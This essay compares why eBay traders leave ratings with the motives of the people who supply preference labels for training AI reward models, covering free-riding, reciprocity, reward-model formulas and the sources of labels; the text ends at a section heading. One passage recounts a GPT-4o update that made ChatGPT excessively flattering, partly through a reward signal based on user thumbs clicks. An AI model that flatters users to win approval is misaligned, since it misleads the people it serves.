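# Why raters give feedback: what eBay's rating system can and cannot teach about the human preference data that trains AI reward models

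## How eBay ratings and AI preference labels are collected

eBay is an online marketplace on which individuals and businesses sell goods to one another. It opened in September 1995, and since 1996 its users have been able to leave public evaluations of each other, called ratings. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, collect a different sort of judgment. They show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reply is a preference label, and developers use large numbers of these labels to train new models.

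Ratings and preference labels both take a little time to give, and most of the benefit goes to people the giver will never meet. In the late 1990s, economists began to ask why eBay traders leave ratings at all. Their answers may also help explain who judges AI answers and how carefully. How much they help depends on the rules for giving each kind of judgment.

### eBay's original rating system

In eBay's early years, a buyer sent money to a stranger who traded under a pseudonym, then waited for the goods. eBay verified little about its users. For buyers, it checked only that the email address was valid, according to *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002). *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) mentions some limited insurance from eBay, but sales had no formal contractual guarantee. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas,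 2003) explains that trust rested mainly on the ratings.

eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, introduced the ratings with an appeal. In a letter to users that eBay has since republished, Omidyar wrote: "Give praise where it is due; make complaints where appropriate." It was a request, and the rules never turned it into a duty. After a sale the buyer could rate the seller and the seller could rate the buyer, and either could leave it alone. A rating consisted of a number, +1 for positive, 0 for neutral or -1 for negative, together with one line of text.

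eBay published each rating at once, and every trader could read it, including the person it was about. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, describe this as the standard arrangement until 2007. Whoever rated second therefore already knew what the other side had written. The rated trader could post a response under the comment, but getting a rating removed was difficult. By 2007 it took a court ruling, a buyer who had failed to pay, or the agreement of both traders.

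At first any user could rate any other, even if they had never done business. From February 1999 eBay required negative ratings to refer to a particular sale, and from February 2000 it required this of all ratings. After that, only the seller and the winning bidder could rate each other.

eBay added the ratings up into a feedback score, which equals the number of different users who have left the trader a positive rating minus the number of different users who have left a negative one. Suppose a seller has 50 positive ratings from 45 different buyers, two neutral ratings, and three negative ratings from three different buyers. The score is 45 - 3 = 42. The five repeat positives add nothing, and neither do the neutrals. A seller with 42 satisfied customers and no complaints at all would show the same 42. The score also lumped together what a person had earned as a buyer and as a seller.

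Shoppers saw this number beside the seller's pseudonym on an item's page, but not in the list of search results. Clicking the score opened the full record, which showed counts of positives, neutrals and negatives for the past week, month and six months, followed by the comments, newest first. Resnick and Zeckhauser note that eBay offered no easy way to search for negative comments. Users could hide their entire record, but not parts of it.

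Ratings of sellers mattered most because buyers had to pay first and trust the seller to send the goods. A buyer's rating therefore mainly helped later buyers who were considering the same seller. The buyer who wrote it had already finished the deal and learned nothing new from the rating.

eBay has changed the system a good deal since: today sellers can leave buyers only positive ratings, according to eBay's *Feedback and seller ratings*, and since March 2026, under eBay's *Feedback policy*, the company itself posts a positive rating for some smooth sales on which the buyer has stayed silent. Most of the research on why traders rate concerns the older rules.

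### From preference labels to a reward model

A preference label starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. One or two language models then produce two answers. Answer A uses a comparison from the playground, while answer B gives a paragraph on wavelengths. A person reads both and picks A. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write such a data point as four items: the prompt, the first answer, the second answer and the label, which is 1 or 0.

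The label does not record why the person chose A or whether the choice was easy. Developers typically discard ties or give them a neutral label. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the methods, describes these binary labels as easy to collect but says they contain little information, since they show which of two answers the person preferred but not by how much.

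During training a language model writes far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices that people would make. Its input is a prompt and an answer, and its output is a single number, the reward r. To connect these numbers with the labels, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

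P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B. Liu and colleagues write the formula as a ratio, exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the version above.

If the reward model gives the playground answer 3.0 and the wavelength answer 0.8, the gap is 2.2. Since exp(-2.2) is about 0.11, and 1 / 1.11 is about 0.90, the model predicts that about nine people in ten will prefer the playground answer. With a gap of zero the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of -2.2 it is 10%. Rewards of 103.0 and 100.8 would give the same prediction as 3.0 and 0.8, because only the gap matters. A single reward therefore means nothing by itself, unlike an eBay score of 42, which is at least a count of people.

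Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. For each labelled pair, the training procedure imposes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.1 if the person picks A and about 2.3 if the person picks B. Each label also pushes the gap up or down with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so a label for A pushes it up with a force of 0.1 and a label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.9. If nine people in ten choose A, the nine pushes of 0.1 balance the one push of 0.9, and the gap stays at 2.2.

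The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Practitioners call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, needs the same labelled pairs but trains the language model on them directly, without a reward model.

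Liu and colleagues point out that the usual set-up treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. This strong assumption fails if the people who supply labels differ from those who do not, or if they stop paying attention. Liu and colleagues model an inattentive annotator as someone who picks at random. If one label in five were picked this way, a true preference of 90% would appear in the data as 82%, and the fitted reward gap would shrink from 2.2 to about 1.5. People's reasons for giving labels can therefore change the rewards used to train a model.

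### Paid annotators, volunteer raters and ordinary users

Many preference labels come from paid crowdworkers or contractors. Developers usually find these annotators through intermediaries; Liu and colleagues name Scale AI, Appen and Outlier. The developer pays for the labels, which benefit both the developer and later users of its models. Annotators may turn a job down, but once they accept it, they normally have to supply answers to be paid.

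Volunteer raters provide labels without pay, through a site or project that exists to collect them. In the OpenAssistant project, volunteers wrote conversations and ranked alternative replies for a public dataset. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The organisers pay the running costs, anyone who uses the results to train or choose models benefits, and volunteers can stop at any time.

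The largest group, at least potentially, is ordinary users who came to a chatbot for their own purposes. Their feedback is mostly a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. They aren't paid for the click, which benefits the developer and future users, and they may ignore the buttons.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer rather than comparing two, as a preference label does, so the Bradley-Terry formula does not apply to it directly. Developers can still use these ratings with a training method called KTO, which requires only answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable.

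Users who never click a feedback button may still contribute training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists users' chats with Gemini apps among the data Google uses to train models, subject to its terms of service and to consent where the law requires it. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI may also train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless the user has opted out. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic may use a chat for training if the user has agreed to share data or reports feedback through the thumbs or feedback buttons. Users may not expect a click to have this effect, which means giving up a little privacy as well as a second of their time. eBay traders also gave up some privacy, since their comments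 appeared in public under their pseudonyms, but they could see exactly what they were publishing.

### How much developers still rely on human labels

Developers still use human labels, but they also use other sources of feedback. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* distinguishes explicit human judgments, signals that developers infer from users' behaviour, judgments written by AI models, and results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks are cheap and reliable where a right answer exists, but they are of little use for deciding whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone.

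According to the survey, posted in August 2026, most large-scale training pipelines still rely mainly on binary preference labels. These labels need not come from people, so their wide use is limited evidence of people's role in training. For example, UltraFeedback, which the survey lists as a binary preference dataset, contains judgments written by the model GPT-4.

Developers' own disclosures are more direct. European Union law requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets its minimum content. Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, last updated in July 2026, lists "human-preference data" in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* uses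 the same wording. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, also from July, mentions preference data in reinforcement learning without specifying whether people or models produced it. But the company's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks.

OpenAI does not mention preference labels in its September summary for GPT-6 Astra. It reports using data that it and its vendors created, some with help from experienced professionals, which may or may not include preference labels. All three companies also report training on AI-generated data, but none gives the proportion of human to machine judgments. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that archives these summaries, criticises them as vague and incomplete. The safest conclusion is that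 at least Google and Anthropic still used human preference judgments in 2026, though outsiders cannot determine how many.

Even an exact count would probably understate the influence of human labels, because they are also used to train AI judges. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) describes a reward model that writes out its reasoning about two answers before giving a verdict. In training, it receives a positive reward when the verdict matches the human label and -1 when it does not. Once trained, such a model can produce any number of further verdicts, and the original labels shape all of them. If those labels came from careless or unusual people, the model may reproduce their flaws at scale.

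### Which motives can operate where

Economists have proposed several reasons why eBay traders rate. One is reciprocity, where a trader responds to a rating with one of the same kind, or rates first in the hope of getting the same in return. Another is warm glow, the satisfaction people get from contributing, regardless of what the contribution achieves. Some traders may also rate because they expect it to benefit them in later trades.

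eBay's rules gave all of these motives something to work on. The other trader was a person, read the rating immediately and could rate back. A paid annotator judges a text, often in reply to a prompt that someone else wrote, and the label disappears into a company's database. A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up is in some ways closer to the eBay buyer, having just received help with a problem of their own, though the help came from a program. Volunteer raters have chosen to contribute, as eBay traders did, but without a sale that prompted them. The annotator's fee adds a motive that eBay's unpaid raters never had, and it creates a problem of its own, namely how to reward honest work when no right answer exists. One proposed solution, peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports compare with those of others, began as a theory for rating sites.

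We therefore cannot assume that everything economists learned from eBay applies to AI. We have to consider separately whether each motive they identified can also influence paid labelers, volunteer labelers, and chatbot users who only wanted an answer.

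## Free-riding: why rate at all when others get the benefit

### Ratings as a public good

Economists call something a public good if keeping out people who haven't paid would cost too much and one person's use leaves just as much for others. Cowen's *Public Goods* gives the example of a fireworks show. The neighbours can watch from their windows without paying, so the show may never take place, even if each of them values it at ten dollars.

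eBay ratings come close to this. Any shopper could read them free of charge, and a rating that a thousand people had already read was just as useful to the next reader. eBay could have charged for access, though, or shown ratings only to people who wrote some. Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999), in *The Market for Evaluations*, credit this point to the economist Hal Varian: the owner of information can credibly threaten to shut people out, which nobody can do with a true public good. eBay chose to leave its ratings open, so to a trader wondering whether to write one, they were a public good in practice.

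People can free-ride on such goods, enjoying them while others provide them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, this becomes a problem when each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, each person loses more by contributing than they gain, and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else's. eBay buyers met all three conditions. A self-interested buyer can read other buyers' ratings without leaving any, and if nobody else rates, the buyer's own rating still won't help them. Not rating is the better choice in both cases, and if every buyer reasons this way, there are no ratings for anyone to read.

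David Hume described the same difficulty in 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. eBay's buyers were like the thousand neighbours. Resnick and Zeckhauser followed 1,000 sellers through 168,680 sales between February and June 1999 and found that 89% of buyer-seller pairs dealt with each other only once. Most repeat deals came within a few days, often because a buyer was combining several items in one parcel, so few buyers would ever need their own rating to remind them what a seller was like.

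Sites that depend on unpaid ratings do run short of them. MovieLens uses its users' ratings to recommend films, but more than 22% of its films had fewer than 40 ratings, too few for accurate predictions, according to a 2003 figure that Chen, Harper and Konstan (2009) cite.

### The participation condition

Narrow self-interest predicts no ratings at all. Since many traders do rate, they must get something else out of it, or care at least a little about the people who benefit. A simple condition allows for both. A person rates if

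w + r + p + (a × B) ≥ c

Here w is warm glow, r is the value of the rating the person expects in return, and p is any payment. B is the total benefit to other people, and a is the weight the person gives to that benefit compared with their own. c is the burden of rating, mostly the time it takes.

Suppose a rating takes 5 cents' worth of a buyer's time and saves 1,000 later buyers an average of a tenth of a cent each, by steering a few of them away from a bad seller. The total benefit is 100 cents, so the rating leaves people 95 cents better off overall. But a buyer who cares only about money and expects nothing back won't leave a rating, because they would give up 5 cents' worth of time and gain nothing.

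With a weight of 0.05, this buyer values a dollar for strangers as much as five cents for themselves, so a × B is 5 cents and just covers the cost. With a weight of 0.01, a × B is 1 cent, and the other 4 cents have to come from warm glow, a hoped-for return rating or a payment. Because the cost is so low, even weak motives can be enough. This also makes the motives hard to tell apart, since a rating looks the same whichever one produced it.

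Harper, Li and colleagues, in *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System* (2005), fitted a similar model to data from 356 MovieLens users. Their model included a benefit that eBay buyers don't get, since rating films on MovieLens improves the user's own recommendations. Users for whom rating took more time and effort rated fewer films, as the theory predicts. Users who had more to gain from better recommendations rated slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model explained 34% of the variation in how many films people rated. Most survey respondents were heavy users, so the results may not hold for casual ones.

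The tenth of a cent in the example is invented, and real ratings differ greatly in how much they tell later buyers. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated how well a seller's record predicts trouble, meaning a neutral or negative rating from the next buyer:

ln(P / (1 - P)) = -3.94 + 0.77 × ln(problems + 1) - 0.51 × ln(positives + 1)

P is the probability of trouble, and "problems" and "positives" count the seller's past ratings. For a seller with no record, P is 1.91%. One positive rating lowers it to 1.34%. After 100 positives it is 0.18%, and the next positive lowers it by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. One complaint about that seller would raise it to 0.31%.

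The first rating of a new seller and the first complaint about an established one are therefore worth far more to later buyers than another compliment. If the 101st positive rating saves each of 1,000 buyers only a thousandth of a cent, the total benefit is 1 cent, but leaving the rating still costs 5 cents, so staying silent is efficient as well as selfish. The number of missing ratings is a poor measure of the harm done by free-riding unless we also know which ratings are missing.

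### How often eBay traders rated

Resnick and Zeckhauser used data from eBay. They took 36,233 items that were listed on 20 February 1999 and sold, and searched for ratings in the six weeks after each sale. Buyers rated sellers in 51.7% of the sales, and sellers rated buyers in 60.6%. (The paper's text once gives the buyers' figure as 52.1%, but the counts in its table give 51.7%.) These figures may be slightly too high, because some traders dealt with each other more than once and a few ratings may have been matched to the wrong sale.

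Buyers' ratings were 99.1% positive, 0.3% neutral and 0.6% negative. The most common complaint in their 111 negative ratings was that they had paid and received nothing. Sellers' ratings were 98.1% positive, and their most common complaint was that the winning bidder never completed the purchase. Resnick and Zeckhauser had informally asked economists to guess these figures, and nobody came close to the true share of negative ratings.

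The ratings were also useful, even though almost all of them were positive. A buyer who applied the formula above could have avoided more than four-fifths of the sales that ended in a complaint, but would also have passed up half of the trouble-free items. At least some sellers cared about their records too. Of 1,580 negative ratings from 1 May 1999, 457 (29%) drew a written explanation from the traders who received them.

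Resnick and Zeckhauser call this pattern a "High Courtesy Equilibrium". They compare rating to waving another driver ahead at a junction, a small favour to a stranger one won't meet again. People do such things because they like to behave well, or because they would feel uncomfortable breaking what might be a rule. If most traders seem to rate politely, others follow. Courtesy also discourages complaints, since many people learn as children to say nothing if they can't say something nice. eBay discouraged complaints too, by making them hard to find and by asking unhappy buyers to contact the seller before posting one.

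In the participation condition, courtesy belongs mostly in w. It explains both why so many traders leave ratings and why so few complain, which free-riding alone does not. But Resnick and Zeckhauser inferred courtesy from traders' behaviour without asking their reasons, so their data can't distinguish traders who rated out of courtesy from those who hoped for a rating in return. Zeckhauser still seemed to find the system's success puzzling, telling Harvard Magazine that "systems that shouldn't work sometimes do" (*Integrity Has Its Price*).

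This kind of courtesy could also protect dishonest sellers. Resnick and Zeckhauser consider a case where honest sellers accidentally disappoint one buyer in ten. Only 0.3% of all sales led to a negative rating, so a disappointed buyer would be about 3% as likely to complain as a satisfied buyer would be to leave praise. A seller who cheated on every other sale could then collect about 30 positive ratings before the first negative. They suggest two reasons why such sellers had not overrun eBay. New sellers had to accept fewer sales or lower prices while they built a record, which made quick fraud less profitable. Buyers may also have become more willing to complain once someone else had, though this was still a conjecture in 2002.

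### What the two sides' ratings show together

Resnick and Zeckhauser also cross-tabulated what the buyer and the seller did in each sale. They grouped neutral and negative ratings together as "problematic".

| | Seller's rating problematic | Seller's rating positive | Seller silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's rating problematic | 54 | 35 | 84 | 173 |
| Buyer's rating positive | 17 | 15,122 | 3,430 | 18,569 |
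| Buyer silent | 342 | 6,403 | 10,746 | 17,491 |
| Total | 413 | 21,560 | 14,260 | 36,233 |

Both sides rated in 15,228 sales, or 42%. Buyers rated in 51.7% of sales and sellers in 60.6%, so if they had decided independently, both would have rated in only 31%. Buyers rated 69% of the time when the seller also did, and 25% of the time when the seller did not.

The gap between 31% and 42% could come from reciprocity, but a mixture of different kinds of sale could also produce it. Suppose half of all sales go smoothly between people who know the site well, with buyers rating 84% of the time and sellers 93%. In the other half, the bidder backs out or the traders are newcomers, and the rates are 19% and 28%. Within each half, whether one side rates doesn't depend on whether the other does. Overall, buyers would still rate in about 52% of sales, sellers in about 61% and both in 42%, almost exactly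 as in the real data. The two halves have to differ a great deal to produce these figures, so some reciprocity seems likely, but we can't tell how much from the table.

Buyers rated first, or alone, in 37.6% of sales. That is nearly three-quarters of the sales in which buyers rated, so at most about a quarter of buyers' ratings could have been replies to a rating from the seller. The other buyers may have hoped for a rating in return, or may have been willing to rate anyway.

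Bad ratings also tended to come in pairs. In 54 sales, the buyer and the seller both left a problematic rating. If their ratings had been unrelated, there would probably have been at most one such sale. Some sellers may have retaliated against a buyer's complaint, or the sale may have disappointed both people. When a parcel is lost in the post, for example, the buyer blames the seller for not sending it, and the seller blames the buyer for an unfair accusation or for demanding a refund. Both leave bad ratings, and each might have done so without seeing the other's.

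Resnick and Zeckhauser acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. After a problematic rating from the buyer, 19.4% of sellers left one too, compared with 1.2% of sellers overall. But sales that upset buyers are also the ones most likely to upset sellers. Their evidence that early praise discourages buyers from complaining is uncertain for a similar reason. When a satisfied seller rated first, only 0.07% of buyers left a problematic rating, compared with 0.81% when a satisfied seller waited or stayed silent. Sellers who rate promptly may also be the ones who answer emails and pack carefully. Later researchers examined the timing of ratings more closely for signs of retaliation.

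### The cost of trying an unknown seller

A buyer can rate a seller only after buying something, so someone has to take a chance on a seller with no record. The information this produces is also a public good.

*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) studied this problem in a laboratory with 144 participants, mostly undergraduates. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer and a seller started with 35 cents each. The buyer could keep the money or send it to the seller for an item worth 50 cents to the buyer. If the seller shipped the item, at a cost of 20 cents, both ended with 50 cents. If the seller didn't ship it, the seller ended with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing.

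The experimenters ran three versions of this market, with 48 people in each. In the first, buyers met a new seller every time, knew nothing about the seller's past, and bought 37% of the time. In the second, buyers still met new sellers but could see each seller's shipping record, as on eBay, and bought 56% of the time. In the third, the same two people traded throughout, and buyers bought 83% of the time.

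Standard game theory predicts equal trade in the last two markets, because buyers had the same kind of information about their sellers in both. Bolton and colleagues attribute much of the gap to who benefits when a buyer tests a new seller. In the market with shipping records, buying from a seller with no history left the buyer with 31 cents on average, 4 cents less than not buying. Buying from a seller who had shipped the last order left the buyer with 40 cents. Buyers therefore did better to let someone else find out whether a new seller was honest. When the same pair traded every round, the buyer who tested the seller also used the result, so a first purchase was worth making.

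Each market had only three sessions, and comparing them gave only weak evidence that buying differed between the first two markets (p = 0.08). The advantage of trading with the same partner was clearer. Rating also took buyers no effort, since the computer recorded every seller's action truthfully and automatically. Bolton and colleagues point out that this makes the system look better than one that relies on people to report. Theorists have often assumed automatic, truthful reporting too, according to *Giving Gossips Their Due*, a paper on how buyers come to share what they know about sellers.

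Avery and colleagues had earlier proposed paying people to go first. In their simplest example, two people are considering the same product, which has an even chance of being good or bad. Each would gain 10 from a good one and lose 12 from a bad one, so trying it without a report is worth (10 - 12) / 2 = -1 on average. If one person tries it and reports back, the other buys only if it is good and gains 10 / 2 = 5 on average. Together they would be 4 better off if one of them went first, but each prefers to wait, so neither tries it. If the one who waits pays the other between 1 and 5 to go first, both are better off.

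With more people, a central broker would have to set the payments. Ideally the broker would get the right number of evaluations, charge everyone the same price for the same thing, pay out exactly what came in, and leave nobody worse off for taking part. Avery and colleagues proved that no scheme can always do all of this. Suppose an evaluation costs Ann 7 and is worth 5 to Bob and 3 to Carol. It should go ahead, since its total value of 8 is more than Ann's cost. But Carol will pay no more than 3, and if Bob pays the same price, the broker collects only 6, which doesn't cover Ann's cost. To get the evaluation, the broker must charge Bob more, find the missing money elsewhere, or force someone to take part.

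The model assumes that evaluators report honestly and that careful evaluations take no more effort than careless ones. It also fits eBay poorly because the rater has already bought the item and only has to spend time writing the feedback. Judging AI answers is closer to the model in one respect, because most of the effort goes into reading and comparing the two answers before reporting a preference. A company that buys preference labels also does much of the broker's job, since it pays the evaluators and recovers the money from its customers. Unlike the broker in Avery and colleagues' model, however, it seeks a profit.

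### When a preference label is a public good

A preference label becomes a public good when it goes into an open dataset, because anyone can then download it and one team's training run doesn't use it up. OpenAssistant's volunteers produced labels of this kind. Willison reports in *Open Assistant* that other teams trained on the project's dataset, but the organisers shut the project down in 2023 because they could no longer justify the burden of running the infrastructure and moderation. Free-riding may have contributed, since teams could use the data without sharing that burden, but the brief account of the closure does not establish this.

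A label that one company keeps on its own servers is easy to copy, but the company decides who gets a copy, so it can keep a rival developer from using the label to train a reward model. Economists would call such a label a club good. Members can share it without using it up, as with a public good, but outsiders can be excluded.

Chatbot Arena falls in between. Its operator, formerly LMArena and now called Arena, publishes rankings that anyone can read and gives researchers part of its anonymised voting data. It has also said that it shares a percentage of the data with the companies whose models it tests. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena sends results for unreleased models privately to the developer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit" before release. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes a paid service through which Arena sells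 the preference signal to AI labs and other businesses. A single vote can thus feed both a free public ranking and a commercial product. Volunteers cannot choose which one their votes support, and those who vote to help the public may misjudge how much they are helping.

A fee that covers paid annotators' time is enough to satisfy the participation condition, but they earn it for careless work too. An eBay buyer who doesn't want to make the effort usually leaves no rating, whereas a paid annotator still has a reason to submit a label. Suppose an annotator receives 50 cents per label, careful reading takes 40 cents' worth of time, and a quick glance takes 5. The careful annotator comes out 10 cents ahead and the careless one 45, and the developer cannot easily tell which of them read the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly treats inattentive and strategic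 labelers as a payment design problem.

### Feedback inside a closed product

A serious objection to treating company-held feedback as a private asset is that a chatbot's users all share the same model. If one user clicks thumbs-down on a wrong answer and the developer uses that click in training, everyone who later asks a similar question may benefit, including people who have never rated an answer. Among users, then, feedback has both properties of a public good, and each user has a reason to leave the rating to others.

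*The Price of Ignorance* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study free-riding among users who can ask a company to remove their data from a trained model. Leaving the data in helps keep the trained model accurate for everyone. Users who remove theirs gain privacy and still benefit from an accurate model if enough others leave theirs in. Those who care less about accuracy are more likely to free-ride. The analysis covers data that people have already supplied and derives their behaviour from assumptions, so it shows how the incentive works but doesn't measure how many people act on it.

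One user's clicks can affect everyone else. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. One contributing factor was an additional reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026, *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*). The flattery also reached people who had never clicked. This shared effect was harmful, so B in the participation condition can be negative even when every rater means well.

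The objection is therefore right about the users, but their position still differs from that of eBay's buyers because a company controls how their ratings are used. eBay published each rating at once and unaltered. An AI developer may ignore a click, use it months later or combine it with other signals, and it can capture part of the value of any improvement by charging higher prices. In the earlier example, a rating cost the user 5 cents and brought others 100, and a user who gave others' benefit a weight of 0.05 was just willing to rate. If the developer captures 60 of the 100 cents, other users keep 40, and the weighted benefit falls from 5 cents to 2. Unless the user also cares about the company's profits, the click no longer seems worth the effort.

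Users seem to notice the company's share of the benefit. In a study with eBay, Frik and colleagues asked 24 eBay staff to assess the feedback forms of various AI products, including eBay's own. One criticism was that a phrase such as "your feedback will help improve the model" mentions a benefit to the company but none to the user. In interviews with 13 eBay users, some saw immediately that feedback could improve the AI, while others doubted that anyone would read it or fix the problem. The interviewees were a small group from a single site, discussing a prototype. Still, their doubts fit the participation condition, since B is zero if nobody reads the feedback.

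An eBay buyer in 1999 who wanted more ratings of a particular seller could only wait for others to write them. An AI developer that gets too few ratings from its users can hire annotators, because it expects to earn back at least some of what better labels are worth. So even if free-riding leaves it short of free feedback, it can still get labels. But annotators can't easily replace the person who asked the question, who often knows better than they do whether the answer helped.

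## Reciprocity between eBay traders

Resnick and Zeckhauser couldn't tell from their 1999 data whether traders were responding to each other's ratings or to the same good or bad sale. Later researchers tried to separate the two explanations by studying the order and speed of ratings, a laboratory market, and rule changes on eBay and Airbnb.

Positive reciprocity means answering praise with praise, and retaliation means answering a complaint with a complaint. Either can be strategic. A seller may praise a buyer in the hope of getting praise back, or retaliate to deter future buyers from complaining. But some people want to repay a kindness or an insult even when they gain nothing. A strategic seller will stop retaliating once it no longer benefits them, whereas an angry one may continue for as long as the rules allow.

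In the participation condition, r is the value of the rating expected in return, which can be negative for a complaint. Suppose a buyer thinks a complaint has a 50% chance of drawing a bad rating, which would do 40 cents' worth of harm. Then r is -20 cents. If writing the complaint also takes 5 cents' worth of time, the buyer needs 25 cents' worth of warm glow and concern for others before complaining is worthwhile.

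### Who rated first

In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton and colleagues analysed 700,000 completed eBay sales from 2006 and 2007, in seven countries and six product categories. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have rated in 49% of sales (0.7 × 0.7), but both rated in about 64%.

Sellers responded more than buyers did to being rated first. They rated 87.4% of the time once the buyer had rated, compared with 51.4% when the buyer had not. Buyers rated 74.1% of the time once the seller had rated and 68.4% when the seller had not. After a smooth sale, many sellers wrote to say that they had left a positive rating and would like one too, or that they would leave one as soon as the buyer did.

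Such notes were strategic, but they also helped other traders by prompting ratings that satisfied buyers might not otherwise have left. Suppose that rating a seller raised the buyer's chance of getting a rating back by 36 percentage points, and that the buyer valued a positive rating at 20 cents. Then r, the buyer's expected gain from a rating in return, would be about 7 cents, more than the 5 cents' worth of time it took to rate. The true effect is probably smaller than 36 points, since a smooth sale may make both sides more likely to rate.

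eBay's Chinese site offers a hint that sellers rated partly to get something back. Ratings from buyers who hadn't proved their identity did not count towards a seller's reputation there, so sellers had little reason to court them. Verified buyers received about five times as many ratings as unverified ones, and gave about five times as many. Bolton and colleagues add that unverified buyers may also have been newer to the site and less attached to it.

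Bolton and colleagues compared buyers' and sellers' ratings using Kendall's tau, a correlation measure that is 1 when the two sides' ratings rank sales in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.884 when the seller rated second and 0.348 when the buyer did. The pattern held in every country with enough data to test it. If both traders had only been describing the sale, the order in which they rated should have made little difference.

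However, part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. A seller who rates first may do so as soon as the payment arrives, before the buyer has opened the parcel. If the item is broken and the buyer complains, the seller has already left praise. A seller who waits will know about the dispute, and may honestly believe the buyer was at fault.

The speed of the replies looks more like retaliation. When a seller answered a buyer's negative rating with a negative one, the median delay was 0.77 days, compared with 2.98 days after a positive rating from the buyer. Bolton and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of the risk that buyers ran. They classed neutral, negative and later withdrawn ratings as problematic. In sales that both sides rated, at least four in five sellers left a problematic rating when the buyer had already left one. When the seller rated first and the buyer then left a problematic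 rating, at most one in four sellers had left one. These shares exclude complaints that the seller never answered.

Buyers apparently knew that sellers might retaliate. In more than 70% of the cases where the buyer left a problematic rating and the seller a positive one, the buyer had waited for the seller to rate first. In *Last Minute Feedback*, Klein, Lambertz and colleagues quote an eBay user who advised holding back a negative rating until the 90-day rating period was almost over, so that the seller would have only hours to respond. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) reports that buyers did become much more likely to leave negative ratings towards the end of the period.

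Retaliation was rare, with both sides leaving a problematic rating in fewer than 1.2% of the sales that both rated. But traders who feared retaliation may not have complained at all, so this figure is weak evidence of how many complaints that fear prevented.

### How many traders rated only in reply

If a buyer rates on day 10 and the seller on day 12, the seller may be replying or may just be slow. Jian, MacKie-Mason and Resnick (2010), in *I Scratched Yours*, tell these cases apart by looking at sales in which only one trader rated. Late ratings in those sales cannot be replies, so they show how often traders rate late of their own accord.

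Invented numbers can illustrate the idea. Suppose 100 sellers haven't rated by day 10 and their buyers never rate, and 15 of these sellers rate later. Another 100 sellers haven't rated by day 10 but their buyers rate that day, and 60 of these sellers rate afterwards. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 15 of the 60 would have rated anyway and about 45 were replying to the buyer's rating. But the groups may differ, because a bad sale may put both the buyer and the seller off rating. In that case, fewer than 45 were replying.

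Jian and colleagues estimate that eBay's buyers and sellers followed a strategy of rating only in reply about 20-23% of the time. The share of ratings that were replies may have been different, because a trader who waits for a partner who never rates will leave no rating at all. For the same reason, a market full of such traders can end up with very few ratings. Let u be the share of traders who rate unprompted and k the share who rate only in reply. The chance that a trader rates is then

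u + (k × u)

because someone in the second group rates only when paired with someone in the first. If u is 60% and k is 20%, 72% of traders rate. If u is 10% and k is 70%, only 17% do, although 80% of traders are willing to rate under the right conditions.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on Bolton and colleagues' figures. If k is 21%, then u must be about 58% for 70% of traders to rate. Both sides rate when both do so unprompted, or when one does and the other replies, so we would expect both to rate in u² + 2uk, or about 58%, of sales. If traders decided independently, both would rate in 49% of sales, but the actual figure was 64%. Reciprocity on the scale that Jian and colleagues estimated would account for a little over half of the gap between 49% and 64%, and differences between smooth and troubled sales could account for the rest. This split is approximate because the two studies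 used different data and the formula treats buyers and sellers as identical.

### Testing two remedies in the laboratory

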